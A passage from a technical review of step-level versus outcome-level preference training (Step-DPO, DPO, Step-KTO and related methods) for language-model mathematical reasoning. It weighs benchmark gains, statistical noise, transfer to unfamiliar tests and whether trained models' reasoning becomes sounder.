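| Qwen2-57B-A14B-SFT | 54.6 | 1.9 | 4.2% | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-70B-SFT | 56.9 | 2.6 | 6.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7 | 3.0 | 7.8% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4 | 1.4 | 4.6% | 1.6 |

Three of these models differ greatly in size but start from almost the same MATH score, between 54.6% and 54.9%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.0 points, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.0, and the 57-billion-parameter model, which uses only about 14 billion parameters for each token, gained 1.9. This suggests that larger models gain more even when starting accuracy is equal, but a one-point difference between gains could easily be chance, because each gain has a standard error of roughly 0.5 to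 0.7 points.

Of the two 72-billion-parameter models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct started out more accurate but gained less than half as much on MATH as Qwen2-72B-SFT. Its developers had already given it preference training, which may have used up some of the possible improvement. However, it gained more than Qwen2-72B-SFT on GSM8K, and DeepSeekMath-RL, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, gained slightly more on MATH than DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT. So earlier training of this kind doesn't reliably reduce the gain.

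Measured starting accuracy also depends on the prompt. Lai and colleagues list Qwen2-72B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH as 59.7% in its developers' report and 69.4% with their own prompt. By the lower figure, it would be slightly weaker than Qwen2-72B-SFT.

Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more unused potential, which Step-DPO brings out. The difference could also come from their training settings. Models above 30 billion parameters got two passes of SFT instead of three, so they may have had more left to learn. The smaller models got eight passes of Step-DPO instead of four, and may have done worse because they trained for too long.

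Only the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 also have DPO scores. Step-DPO's lead over DPO doubled from 0.8 points on the smaller model to 1.6 on the larger, but DPO's own gain rose from a fifth of Step-DPO's to a third. The 0.8-point difference between the two leads is again well within the range of chance.

Zhao and colleagues tested smaller models and found no such growth. Their all-steps training led DPO by 1.0 points with 3 billion parameters and 1.2 with 7 billion. (The 5.4-point lead with 1.5 billion probably reflects the answer format.)

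The source of the training data also complicates this comparison. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to choose the problems and, apparently, to write the rejected text for all three models. The smaller models were therefore trained on a stronger model's mistakes rather than their own, as the 7B model was. A fair test of size would use rejected text generated separately for each model.

In their appendix, Mohsin and colleagues compare DPO and Step-DPO across a much wider range of starting accuracy, from 3.8% to 64.2%, using seven models on DeepMath, HARDMath2 and ProofNet. Step-DPO scored higher in all 21 comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.6 points, and its lead neither grew nor shrank with starting accuracy.

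That would be good evidence that the lead lasts if the scores were more credible. Each test has 150 problems. If two models disagreed on only 15 of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be $\sqrt{15}/150$, or 2.6 points, yet all 21 leads fall within a range of 0.9 points. Some of the noise is shared because every model answered the same problems, but such uniform leads are still surprising. The paper also gives two different DPO scores for Gemma-2 on DeepMath, 27.8% and 27.2%, so the lead there could be either 0.6 or 1.2 points.

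The starting scores are a more serious problem. A single pass over 150 problems can't produce 20 of the 21 scores, including DeepSeek-R1's on DeepMath. The exception is Mistral-7B's 5.3% on HARDMath2, which corresponds to 8 problems.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that the lead shrinks as models improve, but the case for growth rests on one pair of models.

### Larger datasets

Doubling the Step-DPO training data from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs left Qwen2-7B-SFT's MATH score at 55.8%. Qwen2-72B-SFT's score rose from 64.1% to 64.7%, or about 30 more correct answers out of 5,000 problems. If Lai and colleagues kept the number of passes over the data the same, twice as many pairs also meant twice as many updates.

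The Step-DPO paper reports no DPO run with 10,000 pairs, so we don't know how the larger dataset affects Step-DPO's lead. Step-DPO may have stopped improving on the smaller model, in which case DPO would need only 0.8 more points to match it, but DPO may have stopped improving too.

Zhao and colleagues found that ISLA's accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B rose as the dataset grew to 6,000 steps, then fell slightly at 8,000. But ISLA selects the highest-scoring steps first, so the extra 2,000 steps were also the ones it had scored lowest. The researchers suggest that harder or noisier steps may explain the drop.

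The other runs support this explanation. The 6,000 selected steps contain 12% of the tokens, so the full set has about 50,000 steps if the selected ones are of average length. Training on the full set gave an average accuracy 1.3 points lower than training on the selected steps, but 1.7 points higher than training on a random selection of the same size. More step-level data can therefore still help if the added steps are as good as the earlier ones. The experiment compares ISLA only with random selection at different sizes, so it doesn't show whether the lead over DPO changes with dataset size.

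Lu and colleagues present their 20-billion-parameter model as a test of using more data. On that model, Step-Controlled DPO beat DPO with an equal amount of data by 0.6 points on MATH, compared with up to 2.2 on the smaller models, and by 0.3 points on GSM8K, compared with up to 2.1.

This looks like a shrinking lead, but much more than the amount of data changed:

| | Main 7B run | 20B run |
|---|---|---|
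| Model before SFT | Mistral-7B | InternLM2-20B |
| SFT examples | 81,000 | 250,000 |
| Languages in SFT | English | English and Chinese |
| MATH score after SFT | 43.2% | 55.8% |
| Learning rate for preference training | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Number of preference pairs | About 30,000 | Not stated |

The known increase is in SFT data, but the question here is about preference data. The trend also disappears if each model's better DPO run is used as the baseline. With that baseline, the 20-billion-parameter model's 0.5-point lead on MATH is typical, and the main Mistral-7B run is the exception.

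In the experiment by Setlur and colleagues, the step-level method's lead over ordinary DPO on MATH grew with the number of training problems. But their ordinary DPO run lacked an extra loss term and got worse with more data. The lead may have grown only because the fault this term corrects does more damage in longer training.

### What counts as unfamiliar

A test is out of distribution if its problems differ systematically from the training problems. The studies apply this definition differently, so the same test can count as out of distribution in one study but not in another.

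| Study | Problems used for preference training | Tests from outside that set | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Made from GSM8K and MATH training problems | GaoKao 2023, OCW and five easier sets | Source and level |
| Lai and colleagues | Leftover SFT problems and part of AQuA | AIME 2024 and Odyssey-MATH | Difficulty |
| Lu and colleagues | Mainly GSM8K and MATH | APE210K, CMATH and MGSM-zh | Language |
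| Zhao and colleagues | Hard problems from DeepMath-103K | All six tests | Source, and often difficulty |
| Mohsin and colleagues | DeepMath, HARDMath2 and ProofNet | GSM8K, MATH-500 and U-MATH | Source and level |

Lai and colleagues also use "out of distribution" to describe training text. They apply it to a corrected step written by GPT-4 because the model being trained would be unlikely to write that step. This usage concerns how preference pairs are made, not how well the trained model handles new problems.

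### Entrance exams and university problems

Xu and colleagues compared DPO, Step-DPO and Full-Step-DPO on two harder tests. GaoKao 2023 has 385 problems from Chinese university entrance exams, translated into English. OCW has 272 undergraduate problems in science and mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Starting model | Test | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
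| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GaoKao 2023 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | GaoKao 2023 | 20.5 | 11.7 | 19.7 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | GaoKao 2023 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | GaoKao 2023 | 33.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 33.5 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | OCW | 10.7 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | OCW | 12.5 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | OCW | 19.1 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 20.2 |
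| Qwen2-7B-SFT | OCW | 15.8 | 8.1 | 15.8 | 18.4 |

Step-DPO scored below the starting model in five of the eight cases, above it in two and the same in one. Most of the changes were only two or three problems, and the largest was a loss of 10 by MetaMath-Mistral-7B on OCW. Over all eight cases, Step-DPO gave 15 fewer correct answers out of 2,628, a drop of about 0.6 percentage points. Its small average gain on MATH in the same study didn't extend to these tests.

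DPO made Llama-3-8B-SFT and Qwen2-7B-SFT much worse, so comparing it with Step-DPO needs care. The most informative comparison uses DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, the one model that DPO did not make worse on MATH. With that model, Step-DPO and DPO tied on GaoKao 2023, and DPO solved one more OCW problem. With MetaMath-Mistral-7B, DPO scored 4.1 points lower than Step-DPO on MATH but solved 3 more problems on one unfamiliar test and 2 more on the other.

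Full-Step-DPO did better than Step-DPO, improving on the starting model in seven of the eight cases and gaining 46 correct answers in total. Because this total counts results on the same 657 problems four times, it is weaker evidence than a result on 2,628 separate problems, but the difference from Step-DPO is probably real.

Full-Step-DPO trains on pairs of whole solutions and, at the chosen setting, gives the steps fairly similar weights, so the result could equally be evidence for training on whole solutions, provided the loss doesn't damage the model. Full-Step-DPO also used many more pairs than Step-DPO. The result therefore doesn't show that step-level information transfers better to new problems.

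On the five easier sets, which contain arithmetic and word problems, Step-DPO changed the average by between −0.1 and +0.3 points. Two of the sets, GSM-IC2 and GSM-ICM, add irrelevant facts to each problem. Step-level training might help on these, because using an irrelevant number is a mistake in a single step. For DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, Step-DPO led DPO on them by 0.7 and 1.2 points, or 7 and 12 problems out of the 1,000 in each set. Its average lead on that model across all five sets was only 0.2 points.

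### The same two tests in another study

Zhao and colleagues also used GaoKao 2023 and the OCW problems, which they call Minerva Math. The table shows results from both studies. It omits the two models that DPO badly damaged and the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the formatting problem, because the leads on those models are weak evidence about which kind of pair works better.

| Starting model | Step-level method | Lead over DPO on GaoKao 2023 | Lead over DPO on OCW |
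|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Step-DPO | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | Step-DPO | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | All-steps DPO | +1.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All-steps DPO | +2.6 | +0.3 |

The average lead is 0.7 points on GaoKao 2023 and −0.8 on OCW. Step-level training has no clear advantage on these two tests.

Results were similar on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems and the hardest test used by Zhao and colleagues. All-steps DPO scored 0.2 points lower than DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.6 points lower with the 7-billion-parameter model. Step-level pairs helped most on GSM8K, the easiest test, where all-steps DPO scored 4.4 and 2.2 points higher than DPO, even though the models trained on hard problems. ISLA, which uses selected steps, scored 1.0 and 0.8 points higher than DPO on OlympiadBench, so choosing which steps to use may matter more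 on that test than using step-level pairs at all.

### Competition problems

Lai and colleagues tested Step-DPO on two sets of competition-level problems, the 2024 AIME and Odyssey-MATH, without changing the training data. After training, Qwen2-72B-SFT solved 3 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 1, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct solved 4, down from 5, for a combined gain of one problem. These AIME scores don't support Lai and colleagues' conclusion that Step-DPO significantly improved performance on competition problems.

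Odyssey-MATH is more informative. Qwen2-72B-SFT rose from 44.2% to 47.0%, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct from 47.0% to 50.1%. All the published percentages fit a test of 387 problems, which would make the gains 11 and 12 problems. A single score on a test of that size has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so neither gain is convincing alone. Two similar gains are more persuasive, and they are similar to or larger than the gains on MATH.

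These 72-billion-parameter models kept their gains on unfamiliar problems, while the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Xu and colleagues tested mostly didn't. Larger models may transfer what they learn more easily. But neither of the larger models has a DPO score on the competition tests, so DPO might have done just as well.

### Tests in Chinese

Step-Controlled DPO led by 0.5 to 4.4 points on the three Chinese tests, but this may not show that its advantage carries over to a new language, because the model had already been trained on Chinese problems. Its SFT data included 169,000 solutions to problems from the training set of APE210K, one of the three tests. The preference pairs may have included Chinese problems too. Lu and colleagues say that they collected the pairs as before, from GSM8K and MATH, but they also describe the model as trained with Step-Controlled DPO on English and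 Chinese data.

Ordinary DPO also generalized well. The smaller DPO run improved on the starting model by 1.6 points on APE210K and 1.5 on CMATH. Step-Controlled DPO improved on it by 2.2 and 1.9 points, a lead over the smaller DPO run of only 0.4 points on CMATH.

The 4.4-point lead on MGSM-zh is the exception. MGSM-zh consists of GSM8K problems translated into Chinese, and on the English test the same two models differ by only 0.3 points. The lead is more likely due to chance than to a step-level advantage that appears only when the problems are translated.

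### Continuous-utility DPO

Mohsin and colleagues grade whole solutions more finely rather than comparing smaller pieces of text. With outcome-level labels, a solution with one arithmetic slip gets the same label as one that makes no sense. Their method, continuous-utility DPO, instead gives each solution a score between 0 and 1.

The model in training solves each of 450 problems in eight ways, following prompts such as "work backwards" or "verify the result". A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, grades each solution for correctness, efficiency and coherence, and combines the grades into one score, called the utility $U$. If the score is below 0.4, the model in training tries to repair the solution, and the repaired version stays in the data only if it scores higher.

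Training then has two phases. The first teaches the model which approach suits a problem, using 3,150 pairs in which the best of the eight solutions is preferred to one of the other seven. The second uses 2,680 pairs of better and worse solutions that take the same approach.

The method's theory treats a solution's score $U$ as the reward in DPO's derivation. The probability that one solution beats another is then $\sigma$ of the difference in their scores, and the optimal model multiplies each solution's original probability by $e^{U/\beta}$ before normalizing. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1, if one solution scores 0.3 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20.

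But this result requires labels that sometimes favour the worse solution. Labels should favour even a perfect solution over a worthless one only $\sigma(1) = 73\%$ of the time. The pairs that Mohsin and colleagues describe always favour the solution with the higher score. With such labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so minimising it doesn't make the margin match the difference in scores. The printed loss has no term for that difference either, so the scores affect training only through the choice of pairs.

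The paper also claims that with eight solutions per problem, scores are about 24 times as efficient as comparisons for recovering the ranking. That figure assumes randomly chosen comparisons, and the paper acknowledges that choosing them cleverly would reduce the number needed. A sorting procedure would need roughly 24 comparisons, three times the 8 scores needed for grading.

Continuous-utility DPO, which trains on pairs of whole solutions, beat Step-DPO in all 21 comparisons, by 3.0 to 4.5 points. If the scores are right, this lead is larger than the one step-level pairs usually have over outcome-level pairs. But the comparison was unequal, because continuous-utility DPO drew on eight solutions per problem plus the repaired versions, while the Step-DPO run started from one solution per problem.

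Mohsin and colleagues also applied Step-DPO after continuous-utility DPO. Step-DPO added 1.6 to 2.5 points, almost as much as the 1.6 to 2.6 points it added to the original models. This suggests that models can still benefit from step-level pairs after training on whole solutions. Another round of training on whole solutions might have added as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

More finely graded labels did not reduce the need for data. The team trained models on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the second-phase pairs, and measured how often each trained model won held-out preference comparisons. With a quarter of the data, continuous-utility DPO trailed ordinary DPO by 0.8 to 1.2 points on the three models tested. With half the data it led by 1.8 or 1.9 points, and with all of it by 2.2 to 2.5. These comparisons measured preferences rather than correct answers, but they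 give reason not to assume that more detailed feedback helps most when data is scarce.

The results are mixed on problems from outside the training collections. Continuous-utility DPO beat ordinary DPO by at least 1.4 points on GSM8K for each of three models, but it lowered the scores of four of seven models on U-MATH, a set of university problems. The GSM8K comparison doesn't include Step-DPO, so it can't show whether step-level training would transfer better or worse.

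### Models that repair their own mistakes

Most models in these experiments write short solutions in which a wrong step usually ruins the answer. Many reasoning models since 2025 write much longer text, checking their work and often correcting it. In the bakery problem, such a model might write "a quarter of 72, which is 18", notice that only 32 rolls were left, and then reach the right answer.

This weakens step labels from rollouts. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 90% of the time when its solution has no remaining mistakes, and never reaches it when a mistake remains. The table shows what happens after a wrong step, depending on how often the model repairs the mistake.

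| Chance of repairing the mistake | Success rate after the mistake | Chance that four rollouts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 69% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 86% | 0.04% |

If a model repairs the mistake 80% of the time, the rule in *Self-Explore*, which requires all four rollouts to fail, would almost never find it. A rule based on the drop in success, from 90% to 72%, would need about 35 rollouts before the step and 35 after it for the drop to be statistically significant. These models also write longer rollouts.

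A person or GPT-4 can label the first wrong step without this difficulty, but that step may matter less to the final answer than a later failure to notice the mistake. A single-step pair at the first mistake teaches the model to avoid it but not to repair it. An outcome-level pair can include the repair, but if the preferred solution contains the original mistake, training on the pair also makes that mistake more likely.

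Other published methods would need changes too. The word filter that Lu and colleagues applied to correct solutions would remove many successful repairs. The scorer that Xu and colleagues trained would learn from labels that mark every step of a repaired solution as correct, including the mistake.

Even dividing the text into steps is harder. Lai and colleagues began each answer with "Let's think step by step. Step 1:" so that the model would number its steps, but the boundaries are less clear when a model revises its reasoning halfway through a paragraph.

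Mohsin and colleagues included two models designed for long reasoning, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Step-DPO outscored DPO by an average of 1.0 points on Qwen3-8B and 1.1 on the DeepSeek-R1 model, about the same as on the other five models. To get clear steps, the team used training solutions generated with its step-by-step prompt.

The two models may not have been reasoning at full length in these tests. Mohsin and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 66.4% on GSM8K and 56.2% on MATH-500 before training, while the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.3% and 61.4% in tests by Zhao and colleagues. A limit on answer length could explain such low scores and would also leave the models little room to correct themselves. These leads are therefore weak evidence about step-level training for models that correct their own mistakes.

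## Whether the reasoning becomes sounder

All the leads so far count correct final answers, but a model can reach a correct answer through wrong steps. Suppose it solves the bakery problem like this:

1. The baker makes 6 × 12 = 72 rolls.
2. After the morning, 72 − 40 = 36 rolls remain.
3. In the afternoon she sells a third of them, which is 12.
4. That leaves 36 − 12 = 24 rolls.

A solution can reach the right answer through errors that cancel, for example by getting a subtraction wrong in step 2 and turning a quarter into a third in step 3. Checked only against an answer key, this solution counts as correct. Outcome-level training can then use it as the preferred solution in a pair, which makes both mistakes more likely. A labeller who checks each step would reject step 2. Step-level pairs might therefore make a model's reasoning sounder even where they barely raise its score.

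Bad reasoning can also reach a right answer without cancelling errors. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted 131 flaws in right-answer solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers alone. In the largest group, of 34, the model used an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases the correct result appeared with no derivation, which the team calls a miracle step. The model may have remembered some of these answers. When it had to answer without any working, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws.

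### Two early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. For each version, human raters checked the steps of 200 solutions that reached the right answer. The table gives percentages, and in the last column, the lower end of each range counts only errors that both raters marked, while the upper end counts errors that either marked.

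| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed solutions among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-written solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| SFT, then final answers | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
| SFT, then a scorer trained on final answers | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| SFT, then a scorer trained on step labels | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

The top two rows show the best-known result. The two models gave correct final answers about equally often, but the one trained on final answers wrote many more solutions with flawed reasoning. One solution correctly works out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, then states that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reaches the correct total of 12 for two days.

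However, preference training usually starts from an SFT model, so the lower three rows are more relevant. Adding final-answer training after SFT raised the share of flawed solutions by 0.7 points, which is not significant. The models in the last two rows used a scorer both in training and to choose among 96 sampled solutions. Their share of flawed solutions was almost the same whether the scorer was trained on final answers or on step labels.

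The scorer trained on final answers had apparently learned to judge steps. It agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer internally, and they warn that this may not hold outside grade-school mathematics. The comparison may understate the value of step labels, because the step-trained scorer had only 1,560 labelled solutions and started from the other scorer's parameters.

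Lightman and colleagues compared a scorer trained on step labels with one trained on outcome labels. One fixed model wrote all the solutions, each scorer rated many solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answer of the highest-rated one. On recent science and mathematics exams, that answer was right 72.9% of the time with the step-trained scorer and 63.8% with the outcome-trained one. The experiment didn't use either scorer to train a solver, so it can't show whether step labels make a model's own reasoning sounder.

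One of Lightman and colleagues' smaller experiments shows that flawed solutions damage outcome labels. A large step-trained scorer labeled whole solutions right or wrong, and small scorers learned more from these labels than from answer-key labels. The researchers attribute the difference to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The small scorers learned even more from the large scorer's step labels.

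### Step-KTO

The most direct evidence on preference-style training comes from *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by a Meta-led team. *Step-KTO* adds step labels to KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single solutions labelled right or wrong rather than from pairs.

Write $r(y)$ for the log-ratio of solution $y$ and $z$ for a measure of how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model overall. KTO assigns each solution a value

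$$v(y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r(y) - z)\big) & \text{if the final answer is right}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z - r(y))\big) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much right and wrong solutions count. The loss is the average of $\lambda - v(y)$, with whichever $\lambda$ applies. It falls when right solutions gain more probability than the general drift would explain and wrong ones gain less. Step-KTO computes the same kind of loss for each intermediate step, using the step's own log-ratio and label, and adds the two:

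$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-KTO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$$

For the bakery solution with the cancelling errors, the KTO term makes all four steps more likely because the answer is right. If the labels are accurate, the step term makes step 1 more likely and steps 2 and 3 less likely. The printed loss averages the step terms. With three labelled steps per solution and equal settings for both terms, the downward push on a flawed step at the start of training is therefore a third as strong as the upward push. The flawed steps still become more likely, though less so than step 1. If the loss summed the step terms instead, the two pushes on a flawed step would cancel.

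The step labels come from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which sees the correct answer while judging. It is instructed to mark a step negative only if the step is clearly incorrect and prevents the solution from progressing. A solution whose errors cancel out still reaches the right answer, so the judge may not mark those errors negative.

Training ran in rounds on NuminaMath, a large collection of problems up to competition level. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions per problem, and the team dropped problems it always solved. The 8-billion-parameter model trained for three rounds and the larger models for one. The table gives accuracy in percent. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on its own solutions that reached the right answer. IRPO, from Pang and colleagues, adds an SFT term to the DPO loss.

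| Starting model | Test | Before | Rejection fine-tuning | IRPO | KTO | Step-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 60.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AMC23 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME24 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH-500 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | AMC23 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
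| Llama-3.1-70B | AIME24 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH-500 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | AMC23 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | AIME24 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 30.0 |

KTO is the fairest baseline because it differs from Step-KTO mainly in lacking the step labels. Step-KTO beat it in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the other. The leads are small, at 13, 3 and 5 problems on MATH-500 and at most 5 on the other tests, and none is clearly significant by itself. The 8-billion-parameter model's lead on AMC23 is large for a 40-problem test, but it may be unreliable, since Step-KTO was four problems behind KTO on the same test after the first round. A much larger model also judged that model's steps, which gave Step-KTO information that KTO's answer key doesn't provide.

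The study also compares step-level pairs with a repaired outcome-level loss, which is rarely done. After one round on the 8-billion-parameter model, Step-DPO scored 56.8% on MATH-500 and IRPO scored 58.2%. IRPO was also ahead by three problems on AMC23 and one on AIME24. The Step-DPO run left out problems that the model had failed to solve in eight attempts, so the two didn't train on the same data. Still, the result is consistent with the suspicion that a better outcome-level loss removes most of Step-DPO's usual lead.

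### Were the steps any better?

Lin and colleagues measured soundness by counting how many of the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions with correct answers on MATH-500 contained at least one wrong step. The share was 27.3% before training. Over three rounds it fell to 24.6%, 22.6% and 21.1% with KTO, and to 22.9%, 20.8% and 19.9% with Step-KTO.

KTO, which uses no step labels, therefore accounts for 6.2 of the 7.4 points of improvement. The remaining gap of 1.2 points has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be chance. The percentages work out to about 64 flawed solutions among KTO's 303 right answers and 63 among Step-KTO's 316, so Step-KTO produced more sound solutions but about as many flawed ones.

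A different model, QwQ-32B-Preview, evaluated the reasoning from the one that supplied the training labels, so Step-KTO can't have done well simply by learning to produce steps that its own judge would accept. But QwQ often flags errors in sound solutions. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), it accepted only 79.3% of the sound MATH solutions from ProcessBench, a dataset in which people had marked the first error.

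A judge that wrongly flags 20.7% of sound solutions would report a flaw rate of about 21% for a model that made no mistakes, which is almost exactly the rate it reported for the trained models. The false-alarm rate may differ for the trained models' solutions, but the measured flaw rates can't be treated as the true ones. In one of the paper's examples, a solution lists the perfect squares up to 120, includes 121, and then excludes it within the same step because it is too large. QwQ wrongly counts this as an error.

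### How common flawed solutions are

Lu and colleagues found two wrong steps in 87 solutions with right answers, so at most 2.3% of those solutions were flawed, although with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as about 8%. The conditions also favoured a low error rate, because the problems came from GSM8K and MATH, the team's word filter had already removed solutions with visible corrections, and the model ran code for its calculations in the main format.

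Longer solutions give more chances for a mistake. If each step had the same 0.5% chance of being wrong, a 30-step solution would contain an error about 15% of the time. The error rate per step is probably also higher on harder problems.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to judge solutions on a harder collection, DAPO-Math. They found flaws in 20% to 40% of the right-answer solutions from three models. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers alone, its accuracy rose steadily, but its share of flawed solutions stayed near 30%. This differs from the decline that Lin and colleagues measured with KTO, so it isn't clear whether outcome-level training alone makes reasoning sounder.

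Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of a flaw. The judging instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) count skipped steps and random guesses as flaws. Ding and colleagues found that many automatic judges flag trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. By contrast, the human annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) were allowed to ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer.

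In two human audits, which avoid the unreliable judges, flawed solutions made up a larger share of a model's right answers on harder tests. Wang and colleagues audited Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, and Zhang and colleagues audited the 7-billion-parameter version on tests ranging from GSM8K to the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. Larger models don't always reason more soundly: on AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a lower share of flawed solutions than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

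Stronger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning in 2025. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. On these questions, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The team chose the questions because models are likely to take shortcuts on them, so the rates on ordinary problems should be lower.

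An answer key can't label a proof, because a proof has no final number to check. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested early-2025 models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problems, but their proofs often relied on unjustified steps or dismissed a crucial step as trivial. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found similar flaws on problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, including general claims based on a few examples. Those models are now old, but labeling even a whole proof for training still requires someone or something to check its steps.

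### Useful steps and valid steps

Many step-level methods run rollouts and keep the steps from which the model tends to reach the right answer. This shows that a step is useful, but not that it is valid. Mohsin et al. labelled steps this way for their Step-DPO run, as did Hwang et al. and Setlur et al. for their own methods. Even the original Step-DPO chose its preferred steps by whether their continuations reached the right answer.

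An unjustified step can have a higher advantage than a valid one. In the apple-and-pear problem used earlier to explain advantage, doubling the first equation and subtracting the second was a valid step with a success rate of 90%. Suppose the model instead writes, with no reason, "A pear costs $7." The guess is correct and makes the rest easy, so nearly every rollout succeeds. From a starting success rate of 50%, the guess has an advantage of +0.5 and the valid step +0.4. With $\beta = 0.3$, advantage-weighted training multiplies the probability of the guess by 5.3 and that of the valid step by 3.8, before rescaling, so it shifts the model toward guessing.

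Rollouts can also make a valid step look wrong. If the model can't finish a hard but correct approach, every continuation from that step fails. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out this problem and its opposite, in which a wrong step passes because the model later corrects it.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on process reward models. They labelled the steps of the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, and trained a scorer on each set of labels. They trained a third scorer on the human labels in PRM800K. They then tested how well each scorer picked the best of eight solutions, graded by final answer over seven tests, and how well it found the first wrong step on ProcessBench, where a high score requires both locating errors and recognising solutions with no errors.

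| Source of step labels | Solutions | Picking right answers | Finding wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The ranking reverses between picking right answers and finding wrong steps. The differences are small on the first task and may be noise, but they are large on the second. The gap was even wider on solutions with right answers but wrong steps. A scorer trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of rollout labels, located the error in an average of 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the scorer trained on human labels.

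Rollouts and the judge also often disagree about where the error is. When the team kept only the solutions on which the two agreed, about 40% of the data remained. A solver trained on step-level pairs from rollouts may therefore become more accurate without its reasoning becoming much sounder, and a test of final answers wouldn't reveal this.

### Training for valid solutions

Soundness can improve without step-level pairs if the label for the whole solution takes the reasoning into account. *FAPO* gives a reward of 1 to a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 to a right answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 to a wrong answer. In a preliminary run that treated right answers with flawed reasoning as wrong, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose more slowly at first but ended higher than with rewards for final answers alone.

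Mang and colleagues scored whole solutions against a marking scheme written for each problem. The model trained on these scores solved 62.6% of the same AIME problems with valid reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% after training on final answers. Miracle steps fell by 71%. Both studies used reinforcement learning, so preference pairs may not give gains of the same size, but the same labels could be used to remove flawed solutions from the preferred side of outcome-level pairs.

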